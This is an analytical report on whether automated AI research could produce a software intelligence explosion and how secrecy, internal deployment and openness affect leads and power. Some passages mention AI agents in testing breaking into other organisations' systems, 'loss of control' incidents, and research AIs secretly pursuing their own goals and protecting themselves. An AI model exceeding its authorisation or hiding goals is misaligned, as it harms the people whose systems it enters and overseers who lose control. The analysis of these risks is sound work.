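If *r* is 2, research input has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41, to double the software level. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers do this work, so it takes 1.41 / 2 = 0.71 times as long. If *r* is 0.5, research input has to grow fourfold, and each doubling takes 4 / 2 = 2 times as long as the last. In general, the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

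2^(1/*r*) / 2

This factor is 1 when *r* is 1. When *r* is above 1, progress accelerates even without more chips. The first doubling in the table takes two months, the slower end of Forethought's rough estimate for the period just after full automation.

| *r* | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the first five doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
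| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 62 months |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | 20 months |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 5.6 months |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | 4.9 months |

Taken literally, the model fits infinitely many doublings into less than seven months when *r* is 2. Forethought doesn't expect that, because even perfect software can get only a limited amount of work out of a fixed stock of chips. As software approaches this limit, *r* must fall towards zero, and progress starts to slow once *r* drops below 1. The limit may still be far above the level of the first automated researchers, since there is no obvious reason why human ability should be close to the maximum.

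Forethought estimated *r* by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. For algorithms of all kinds, the median improvement was 28% a year over several decades, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 4, though Forethought warns against relying much on this figure. It also looked at AI software specifically and allowed for gains that efficiency figures miss, such as new abilities. Its best guess for *r* was about 1 to 4.

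Developers made those past gains while their compute was growing. For a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowered its estimate to about 0.5 to 2. This range includes the critical value of 1, so it is compatible with both an explosion and a fizzle. Forethought considered an explosion "at least decently likely". It added that even a fizzle might bring another year or so of progress at today's combined rate from better software, better chips and higher spending.

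An *r* above 1 might also last only briefly if AI systems are good at improving some parts of the process and bad at others. Suppose that two steps in training each use half of the compute, and that AI systems can improve only the first. Making the first step ten times as efficient reduces the total compute from 100 units to 55. Even if the first step needed no compute, the total would be 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the outcome a "growth spurt", and expect AI to help most where people or programs can check results with little effort.

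### Experiments need chips

The main objection to the model is that researchers need to run experiments. If developers found better methods in the past because they could run more and larger experiments every year, adding researchers without adding chips may achieve little. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, told Transformer that automating research effort would be useful but would not by itself produce enormous gains. Davidson called limited compute the strongest objection to a software intelligence explosion.

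Fixed hardware may also make new ideas harder to find. Each increase in scale has let researchers discover methods that only help large models, and without further increases they would lose this source of easy discoveries.

Forethought gives several replies. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. They could also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. A very large number of automated researchers could check every experiment for mistakes before running it, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and analyse the data more thoroughly than people have time for. They could also concentrate on work that needs little compute, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

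These replies make it unlikely that progress would stop, but they don't show that *r* would stay above 1. The reply about small experiments is weakest for the methods that have mattered most in the past, because their value is hard to see at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu's attempt to measure how far researchers can replace the compute used for experiments, but the findings were inconclusive.

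Training time is a further obstacle, because progress can't speed up indefinitely if each new generation of AI researchers needs a training run of several months. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could finish in a third of the time and still train with the equivalent of ten times the compute. Forethought therefore expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. However, developers would be under strong pressure to use every gain for a stronger model, especially if they were competing companies.

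### One project or five?

Forethought's model treats AI research as a single effort. Comparing one project that pools all the research with five equal projects that share nothing shows what secrecy could change. This illustration uses invented numbers, and *r* is 2.

All the projects start from the same public knowledge, which took 100 units of research to produce. Human researchers together do another 100 units a year. If they pool their work, total research doubles to 200 units in a year, and the software level, which grows with the square of total research, rises fourfold. If they split evenly into five separate projects, each project reaches only 120 units in a year, and its software level rises by a factor of 1.2², or 1.44. Each project needs five years to reach the level the pooled project reaches in one.

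AI systems then take over the research, and each of the five projects has a fifth of the chips.

| | One pooled project | Each of five secret projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software level after a year of human research | 4 times | 1.44 times |
| First doubling with AI researchers | 2 months | 10 months |
| Second doubling | 1.4 months | 7.1 months |
| First five doublings | 5.6 months | 28 months |

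For simplicity, both columns of the automated stage start at the same software level. The secret projects take five times as long for each doubling, but each doubling is still shorter than the last. Secrecy delays the explosion in this model without preventing it, because *r* doesn't depend on the number of projects. For the same reason, pooling the work couldn't produce an explosion if *r* were below 1.

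In this example, secrecy could slow research by at most a factor of five. A project with five times as many researchers rarely makes five times as much progress, because some get in each other's way. In a common economic formula, which Cunningham and colleagues also use, progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power. If the power is 0.5, pooling the five teams makes research 5^0.5, or about 2.2, times as fast. Five independent teams would also try different ideas, while a single project might commit to the wrong one.

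In reality, frontier companies also learn a lot from each other. If each of the five learned half of what the other four discovered, its yearly research input would be worth 20 + 40 = 60 units instead of 20. The prospect of profit can close the remaining gap by raising research spending. For the secret projects to keep up with the pooled one, total spending would have to rise fivefold with no sharing, but only by two-thirds if the companies learned half of each other's discoveries. The net delay from today's secrecy could therefore be quite small.

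Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, concluded instead that sharing can decide whether the loop sustains itself at all. His model has a "reproduction number", the extra research productivity that an improvement brings divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. It works much like Yudkowsky's *k* and has the same threshold of 1.

Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own. If they share with one another and each gains 0.2 from each of the other two, the total is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1. Because this is above 1, sharing would lead to an intelligence explosion that none of them would reach alone.

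The two models differ in what a laboratory gains from its rivals. In the illustration with five projects, all of them work through the same ideas, so sharing only saves time. In Burtsev's model, a rival's improvements add to the effect of a laboratory's own. This could happen if one company were good at collecting data and another at designing experiments. The assumption of duplicated work is more plausible for frontier companies, because they run similar programs and hire similar people. It may be less plausible for the whole field, which includes universities and makers of free software.

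Burtsev also simulated closed laboratories and an open field. He set research effort 20% lower in the open field, the kind of loss that Bostrom worried about. AI still went from broad competence to far greater ability in 2.8 years there, compared with 6.1 years in the closed laboratories. He chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data, and he assumed strong sharing in the open field. The result therefore shows only that sharing could make up for lower research effort.

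In his model, the one advantage of closed laboratories is a shorter development cycle, 0.3 years instead of 0.5. He assumed that improvements return to research faster inside one organisation. Cycle length matters more as research gets faster. With a reproduction number of 2, a gain can double at most about once per cycle, however many researchers a project has.

### Researchers that can be copied

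Secrecy usually keeps a team small, because each new employee might take the secret to a competitor. AI systems that do research weaken this limit, because a company can run as many copies as its chips allow without hiring more people.

In 2025, Forethought estimated that the chips needed to train a frontier model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. This number should grow as models get larger. Under the rule that training data should grow in step with model size, a hundredfold increase in training compute is used to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much compute to run, but a cluster large enough to train the model can run ten times as many copies.

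If 5,000 people worked on frontier AI and the world's AI companies could together run a million AI researchers of similar ability, five secret projects of equal size would have 200,000 AI researchers each. That is 40 times the number of people in the field. Each project would miss whatever the other 800,000 discovered, but it could still move much faster than an open community of human researchers.

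The first automated researchers might be much less productive than this. Forethought notes that if a model had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. A secret project with a fifth as many copies would then do the work of a fairly small team until its software improved.

Human staff may also remain a limit for some time. The Decoder reports that code review by people has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, though the company has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. This bottleneck would slow a secretive company that trusts only a few employees to check its most important code more than one that trusts many. Compute would be limited too, because chips can't be copied the way AI researchers can. Five secret projects might have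 plenty of researchers and still waste much of their compute on the same experiments.

Automation could also make companies more secretive. At present they need to show their best models to win customers and investors. Davidson told Transformer that this might change if a company's own AI systems drove most of its research, because the company could gain more by keeping its newest model from its rivals. The rivals would then have to discover more for themselves.

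### How far has automation gone?

Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its research in August 2026, but that the company has found no sustained doubling of its research pace. These findings are consistent, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long and research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). AI also helps with the other 74%, but much of the time saved may go into checking and waiting for experiments.

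OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a few days, under human direction. By that definition, people still choose what to work on.

Other figures suggest larger effects. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them:

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4–2 times as productive with AI, by their own estimate |
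| Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times as productive, by staff's own estimate |
| Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as many lines |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used by AI for coding | 100 times as large after six months |

The first three figures measure different things, and none measures the speed of research. More lines of code needn't mean more discoveries, and people may misjudge how much time a tool saves them. The last figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because the share can't exceed 100% and so must have started at 1% or less. In tests, AI systems generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they often failed at complex debugging.

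Cunningham and colleagues used such figures to estimate whether the loop already sustains itself. Their condition is the product of three quantities:

1. **The return to research**, which plays the same part as Forethought's *r*. They put it at about 1, because software efficiency and research input each seem to triple every year.
2. **The effect of better software on capability.** Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
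3. **The effect of capability on research.** They estimate that each extra point has made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared.

A doubling of software efficiency therefore makes research about 1.5 times as productive. With a return of 1, research productivity would have to double for the loop to sustain itself, which would require an effect of about 15% per point. The researchers conclude that AI progress has not reached this stage, but that the effect per point has been rising.

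The first quantity is at least as uncertain as the third. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that software becomes three times as efficient each year, but they also list Epoch AI's best guess of ten times. If research input still tripled each year, that guess would give a return of ln(10) / ln(3), or about 2.1. The loop would then sustain itself if research productivity rose by a factor of only about 1.4 for each doubling of software efficiency. But if companies now use far more AI labour in research, as OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests, research input is growing faster than the calculation assumes and the return is lower.

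Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling, which is some evidence against a strong loop but doesn't rule out a weak one. As Burtsev notes, a loop that has only just become self-sustaining can look like ordinary progress for some time.

### What secrecy hides

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests can measure what AI systems can do but not how much they speed up AI development. Evidence about the speedup has to come from inside AI companies. Public tests also quickly become too easy to measure further progress. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can use a published paper's code and data to reproduce its results, scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

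Outsiders therefore depend on the companies' own figures. A company may overstate how much research its AI does if it wants investors, or understate it if it fears regulation. Companies also measure this differently, so the published figures don't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI has automated more of its research.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a second way to calculate the effect of each capability point on research, which could be used to test the 9% estimate. They multiply the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by a factor that older studies put at 0.15–0.3. Even at 0.3, an effect of 9% would require a share of 30%, and the critical 15% would require about half the budget. They found no public data on this share and guessed that it is still low. If it is, the 9% is too high, the factor from older studies is out of date, or companies spend too little on running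 AI researchers.

Publishing that share would reveal nothing about how a model works. The paper also suggests asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would give outsiders some evidence on whether a shortage of chips would stop a software intelligence explosion, without exposing any code or model design.

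## Could one small group pull far ahead of the rest?

Competitors have mostly caught up with the leading AI companies within about two to ten months. At today's pace of progress, a lead that long is a modest advantage. It would be a much larger one if the leader's research sped up, because the leader would get much further in the same time.

### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

The numbers in this illustration are invented. A leader is four months ahead when its AI systems take over most of its research, and it then progresses at five times the ordinary rate. The table measures progress in "ordinary months", the amount the field used to gain in one month. Zero is the followers' level when the leader speeds up.

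| Months since the speed-up | Leader | Followers who copy everything | Gap | Followers who copy nothing | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 34 | 14 | 20 | 6 | 28 |
| 12 | 64 | 44 | 20 | 12 | 52 |

Followers who copy everything reach each level four months after the leader. For the first four months after the leader speeds up, they are still copying its earlier work, so they move at the old pace. After that they also progress five times as fast, and the gap stays at 4 × 5 = 20 months of progress at the old pace. That is about the time between OpenAI's o1-preview, in September 2024, and GPT-5.5 Pro, in April 2026.

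If none of the leader's extra progress spills over and followers continue at the ordinary rate, the gap is 28 months of ordinary progress after half a year and grows by another four each month. Real followers would probably get some, but not all, of the leader's extra progress. If they got half of it, four months late, the gap would be 36 months of ordinary progress after a year and still growing.

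The usual measure of lag, in months, would hide most of this. After six months, followers who copied nothing would be at level 6, which the leader had passed 5.6 months earlier. Their measured lag would have risen only from 4 months to 5.6, while the gap in capability had grown sevenfold. For the first four months, the two kinds of followers would also be at the same level, so nobody could tell from the gap whether the leader's new methods would spread.

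A fivefold speed-up is a generous assumption. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use a slower example in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, in which algorithms become nine times as efficient each year instead of three times. A year's usual gain then takes six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but in the table's terms it is a doubling. A four-month lag would then settle at a gap equal to eight months of progress at the usual pace. Anthropic has not yet found even a sustained doubling of its own research pace.

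But the speed-up might not stay constant. If returns to research are high enough that each improvement comes faster than the last, the gap keeps growing even if followers copy everything after four months. It stops growing only when the leader's progress levels off.

### Keeping the best model in-house

A leader could reduce spillover by not releasing its best model. Stix and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Like Davidson, they expect companies to do more of this to keep their newest models from rivals. They add that a company that can run the equivalent of millions of AI researchers may gain more from using them than from selling access to them.

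AI companies have already kept models to themselves for long periods. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a program that imitates a speaker's voice, in late 2022 and did not make it public until early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. The start-up Safe Superintelligence says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which suggests it will keep all earlier models in-house.

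These cases show that companies can delay releasing a model, but not that they did so to outgrow their rivals. Stix and colleagues themselves attribute the delay of Voice Engine to caution. Outgrowing rivals becomes a stronger motive for delay only when a model can do enough research to make up for the lost sales.

Outsiders might not notice a software intelligence explosion inside a company. It could run on chips the company already had, so there would be no unusual construction or hardware purchases. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), governments and the public can see little of how companies use their own systems, and most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system. Outsiders could in principle estimate how many chips a company needs to serve its customers and how many that leaves for other work, but a large remainder would not be suspicious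 in itself, because companies already use most of their chips for research.

### Workers who don't change jobs

Secrecy has usually failed because people talk or leave. A government that wanted human researchers to keep complete secrecy could confine them for years, record their conversations and interrogate them regularly, but few good researchers would accept this, and those who did would probably work badly. A company can easily impose similar conditions on AI workers by logging everything they write, deleting their memory of each task when it is finished and showing each one only the code it needs.

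Fewer people would also need to know about the plan. A small group of scientists might direct thousands of AI workers. The company could move its other researchers to less sensitive projects, rather than dismiss many of them at once and risk revealing the plan. The remaining staff could work with AI assistants that had access to restricted information but did not share it with them.

An employee who found out would still have to convince the public. AI companies have made so many striking claims that a post saying "our AI now does almost all of our research" could easily pass for marketing. Internal documents or records of the AI's work would be better evidence, but copying them would carry a serious legal risk for the employee. If the explosion lasted only a few months, journalists and officials might not finish checking the claim in time.

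However, AI workers are not yet as easy to contain as this argument assumes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed security incidents in which test versions of their systems accessed other organisations' platforms. OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. A company trying to hide an intelligence explosion would risk exposure if its AI workers broke into other people's computers, since the victims might notice and report it.

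### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers whether companies would release AI systems that could greatly speed up AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The remaining five came from other businesses and non-profits.

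Twenty of them gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave a mixed answer, for instance that it would depend on the company. The abstract gives a higher number, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced systems for internal use. This claim is broader, which may explain the difference, but the paper doesn't reconcile the two figures.

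The participants' reasons are more informative than the totals:

| Reasons to keep the model internal | Interviews | Reasons to release it | Interviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivals would use it to catch up | 12 | The company needs revenue and investors | 10 |
| The company needs its chips for research | 10 | Governments would step in | 7 |
| Others might copy or misuse it | 6 | The company's culture or business model favours openness | 6 |
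| | | Outside customers have expertise that the company lacks | 4 |
| | | The secret would get out anyway | 3 |

A former frontier researcher thought that $100,000 of compute might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. If that were right, selling the compute to an outside customer would be worthwhile only at ten times its cost. A start-up founder replied, in effect, that researchers think about superintelligence while their employers have to raise another $20 billion every year. One participant at a frontier company said, "The US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them."

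The sample is small, and most people invited did not take part. Many participants had published on self-improving AI or were recommended by others interested in the subject, so they may have taken the idea more seriously than most researchers do. Field and colleagues also used Anthropic's Claude to sort the answers into categories. The study is a good source of arguments, but it is weak evidence of how common each opinion is.

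### What might hold a leader back

Several companies are close together at the frontier, which limits how far any of them can get ahead by starting first. In the illustration, a rival that was one month behind and copied everything would end up only five months of ordinary progress behind, instead of 20. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a small head start would lead to a local explosion, but it holds only if the rival soon finds whatever caused the speed-up. If the leader hides that step and the rival takes a year to find it, a one-month lead grows to about four years of ordinary progress (1 + 12 × 4 = 49 months).

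A company also needs revenue, and most of it comes from people who want the best model available. The pressure to earn revenue is strong at present. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Bloomberg, and Anthropic was about to list its shares. Investors who pay such prices expect sales to grow.

The pressure would weaken as the lead grew. A company 20 ordinary months ahead could sell a model that was 15 ordinary months old and still have the best product on the market. One PhD student in the interview study similarly expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell smaller models distilled from it. The need for revenue therefore seems more likely to prevent a secretive company from getting far ahead than to stop one that is already far ahead.

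A limited supply of chips is harder for a leading group to overcome. Suppose five companies have equal numbers of chips, and ordinary progress triples software efficiency each year. A company with a lead equal to 20 months of ordinary progress would get 3^(20/12), or about 6.2, times as much out of each chip as its rivals, so it could do more computing work than the other four combined. With a lead of eight such months, the factor would be only 2.1, and the four rivals together would still have almost twice the leader's capacity.

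The leader could use its profits to rent more chips, but some of the largest chip owners are its competitors. They might refuse to rent to a company about to overtake them, and governments could restrict chip sales, as the United States has done with China. A lead in software also wouldn't help the company build a chip factory much faster.

Some leaks would continue. Keeping a model in-house stops competitors from distilling it, and using AI workers leaves fewer people who could take know-how to a competitor. Neither prevents theft, however. A thief who stole the weights of an automated researcher, and had enough chips to run it, would get something close to the leader's whole research staff.

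Progress might also slow. Suppose the leader in the illustration reaches a limit after six months, at level 34. Followers who copy everything reach that level four months later, while those who copy nothing and stay at the ordinary rate reach it 28 months later. Diminishing returns therefore make a lead temporary, but a lead of more than two years could still matter a great deal.

Further gains in intelligence may become less valuable as well as harder to achieve. If a cheap model can already do most of what customers want, a much better one won't earn its owner proportionally more. This seems plausible for writing emails but less so for hacking or research, where the hardest tasks are often the most valuable and a slightly weaker model may fail at them completely, as Kimi K3 did in the browser-hacking test.

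### Restricted and unreleased models in 2026

In late June, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* that OpenAI was first offering the model to a "small group of trusted partners". Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Arrived with a New Kind of Release Gate*, treated the preview as a sign of a wider question about who gets powerful models first and what role governments play in the decision. The restriction soon ended for at least some users, and by mid-August a mathematician at New York University had been using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the model's three variants, in his own research.

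A company can also release a model but withhold some of its abilities. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests, and often keep a "helpful-only" version that complies with every request. Their own staff may therefore have a more capable hacking tool than customers do, even if both use the same underlying model. This kind of restriction creates a large gap between internal and public capability on a few dangerous tasks, and close to none on most others.

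OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, saying the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Safety problems can keep a model internal even when the company would like to sell it, and may also make it less useful for the company's own research.

The most striking evidence comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations that describe fluid motion can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", which OpenAI had just released.

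According to N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?*, OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August. It set the model to work on the open prize problems on 1 September, and a large group of AI agents arrived at a solution about 88 hours after the first agent started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. So after about a week of training, the model was already doing work that OpenAI considered beyond its newest product.

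In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI had reportedly spent millions of dollars on compute for Navier–Stokes, so it was unclear whether the model was better or had simply been given far more resources than a customer could buy. The October results needed much less compute. Nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, and the average result took as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive service for individuals.

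How far was this ahead of what the public had? OpenAI's earlier announcements suggest a lead of weeks or months:

- In July 2025, an experimental model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) says that OpenAI had no plans to release it in the following months, though one researcher thought a release possible by the end of the year.
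- In August 2026, as described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra made progress on ten open problems. Finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra about a month later.
- OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 81 days after it began training the Navier–Stokes model, a period that included the pause in training its most capable systems. Bloomberg doesn't say whether the two models are related.

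The gap in capability is much harder to measure than the gap in time. The obvious test would be to give GPT-6 Astra the same 4,000 problems and the same compute, and count how many it solved. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. A model may also be less useful for AI research than its results in mathematics suggest, because a computer can check a proof without running experiments. A model that is far better at proofs might speed up AI research only a little if a shortage of chips is limiting experiments.

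Outsiders also have to take some of the claims on trust. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI announced another major result about the theory behind particle physics in late October, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably a different but correct solution.

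### How a rumour reached a rival

The Navier–Stokes episode also shows how quickly information travels between competitors. Tristan Buckmaster, the New York mathematician, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. They used Claude and OpenAI's programming assistant Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Willison (2026) says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that rumours about it spread among mathematicians. OpenAI says it heard on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and that this was partly why it put its own model to work on them.

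OpenAI thus went from a rumour to a solution in under five days. Rediscovery has always been easier for people who know that something is possible, but rivals needed months to match o1 and GPT-3. If AI systems can shorten the search to days, a leader may find it very hard to keep a method exclusive once a rival suspects that it exists. The faster search would help only rivals with a comparable model and the chips to run it, so it favours an explosion shared by a few companies.

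Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on the drafts that he and Alpöge had entered into Codex, and says he got no answer about training. OpenAI said that its agents and researchers had no access to the pair's work before publication and had not looked up their data. But it did not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. If customers' research can improve a company's next model, some knowledge flows to the leading company as well as away from it.

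The episode is evidence against the most secretive scenario. OpenAI announced what its new model could do 11 days after it started training, presumably because the publicity was valuable. The public therefore soon knew that a stronger model existed, although they could not use it. Other companies also announce their progress, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) mentions advances by Anthropic and Google. A company that cared most about speeding up its own research might keep its progress secret, since announcing proofs impresses investors but revealing a faster training program would mainly help rivals.

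A small team can evidently be ahead of the rest of its own company for a while, and its colleagues may not know. Willison quotes a post about the 2025 Olympiad model, apparently by OpenAI's Noam Brown. According to the post, staff at a frontier company usually know about new capabilities months before anyone else. But the Olympiad result came from a small team and surprised many researchers at OpenAI. It was not a hidden lead, because it became public almost at once.

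### What a large lead would be worth

A company 20 ordinary months ahead would have better AI workers than anyone else and could run more of them on each chip. It could do more research, find security flaws before others could fix them, and compete in any business that consists mostly of work on computers. It would also be well placed to keep its lead, because it could assign most of its AI workers to extending it.

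Many things would still take time or need other people's consent. The company would depend on suppliers for chips and electricity. Designing a drug in an afternoon wouldn't shorten the clinical trials much. The company would also still operate in a country with courts and police, and the government could order it to stop if officials understood what was happening.

To gain power over everyone else, a group would therefore have to keep its lead long enough to turn it into money, weapons or political influence, and do so before others respond. Stix and colleagues think secrecy makes the last step much easier. If an intelligence explosion gives no visible warning, a company or a few people inside it could build up unprecedented productive capacity before anyone tried to limit it. They warn that this could disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or abruptly.

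Automation could also remove checks inside the company. At present, a chief executive who wanted to train a model to secretly favour him when governments and businesses used it would need help from engineers, who could refuse or talk to a journalist. If AI workers did the engineering, he might not need anyone's help. These checks could disappear even if nobody planned to seize power, because AI workers are cheaper and human reviewers slow them down.

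Whoever first held this power might not keep it. Outsiders can threaten or bribe three people more easily than 3,000. A government could also take over an automated company without its staff's cooperation. Stix and colleagues also describe how the AI systems doing the research could secretly pursue their own goals and use their access to chips and code to protect themselves. The company's leaders would then no longer control those systems, even though the company would appear to be far ahead.

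None of this is inevitable. A company could assign some of its AI workers to audit the others and report to the board or a regulator. Automation may also make the remaining human researchers more productive, and so more worth employing, at least for a time. If only one or two companies were capable of an intelligence explosion, a government would have fewer to monitor than if dozens were, though it would first have to identify them.

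The abstract of the interview study by Field and colleagues lists concentrated power among the concerns that participants raised most often, but by the paper's own count it came up in only six of the 25 interviews. Seventeen participants worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. That could happen without one group pulling far ahead, because the gap between AI developers and everyone else would grow even if five companies advanced together. If they all progressed at five times the ordinary rate, a parliament that took two years to pass a law would face ten years' worth of ordinary progress in that time.

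## Should leading code be shared, guarded or inspected?

A company that keeps its code secret may gain power that nobody outside can check. If it publishes the code, it can no longer decide who uses it. It could also keep the code private but let selected outsiders examine its models, plans and safety work.

### The case for sharing

Openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying in an interview that Bostrom quotes that if everyone has AI powers, no small set of individuals can have "AI superpower". Bostrom adds that a firm promise to share could make a race less intense, because developers who expect to benefit from advanced AI even if a rival builds it first have less reason to put speed before safety.

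Outside researchers can also find mistakes that a developer misses. Bostrom suggests that their help may be worth more for safety than for capability, because developers can more easily deceive themselves about safety. They soon notice if a model is less capable than they believed, because it fails at something, but a model that is less safe than they believed may work well for a long time before it does any harm. Everyone benefits from safety, so outsiders and their funders may also be more willing than a company to work on it.

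When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can study the model's internal calculations or repeat an experiment on it without the developer's permission. But the developer can't recall the weights, and users can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Supporters of release often reply that a model does little extra harm if people could do the same things with other models and tools. This argument is much stronger for a model a year behind the frontier than for the most capable model in the world.

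Publishing training code might spread power less widely than Musk hoped. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data. Bostrom thought this could favour existing governments and ordinary people, because computing power was fairly widely distributed, whereas any one company might make a decisive breakthrough. His argument looks less reassuring now that a few companies own so much of the world's AI compute.

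Openness can even help a small group build an advanced system first. Suppose the system requires three discoveries, and a group's chance of making each one is proportional to its size. A group ten times as large as another is 1,000 times as likely to make all three if everyone works in secret, but only ten times as likely to make the third if the first two are public. Bostrom therefore expected openness to favour small groups if chips are plentiful and only a final insight is missing, and to favour the owners of chips if hardware is the limit.

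### Bostrom's argument about racing

Bostrom's main worry about open code was its effect on competition in the last stages before superintelligent AI:

1. Open code removes one of the main differences between developers, so more of them are close to the front.
2. In a close race, a leader can't pause without losing the lead. Bostrom imagines a method of control that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works.
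3. A leader also can't afford a safety measure that weakens its system, for instance by making it run a hundred times slower.
4. The more competitors there are, the likelier it is that at least one will go ahead without the safety work.
5. The first superintelligent system may therefore come from a developer that skipped it.

A developer with an eight-month lead can do the six months of work and still finish two months ahead of a rival that skips it. With a one-month lead, it would finish five months behind. The more developers there are, the less likely it is that all of them do the work. As an invented example, if each developer independently has an 80% chance of doing it, the chance that all of them do is 51% with three developers and 11% with ten.

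The second step depends on when the safety work can happen. If researchers can do most of it in advance on weaker models, the leader has little left to do at the end. The argument also assumes that a leader would use its extra time for caution, but it might use the time to get further ahead.

Bostrom doubts that many AI systems would make the world safer by keeping each other in check, as some people hope. The systems might all ignore human interests, and developers who share code would tend to build similar systems with the same flaw.

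### A close race without shared code

The first step no longer describes the difference between an open and a closed field very well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share no training code, but they have overtaken each other within weeks, so secrecy has not given any of them the slack that Bostrom hoped a leader would have. Secrecy probably limits the number of competitors, since published code would help Meta, SpaceXAI and several Chinese developers catch up. In the example above, publication would raise the number of developers from three towards ten.

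Leading companies have been able to delay work briefly and remain competitive. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but by late November it had the second-best model on the Artificial Analysis index. OpenAI does say that tighter security for its training and testing environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But these pauses lasted weeks, and no leading company has shown that it could stop for six months.

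Skipping safety work can also slow a company down. In July, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face's systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Lawsuits and accidents give companies a reason for caution that Bostrom's five steps omit. That reason would be much weaker in a local explosion, where the first developer might be beyond anyone's reach before a court could act.

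### Openness about what?

A developer doesn't have to be equally open about everything. Bostrom assessed several kinds of openness separately:

| What the developer reveals | Main benefit | Main drawback | Bostrom's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
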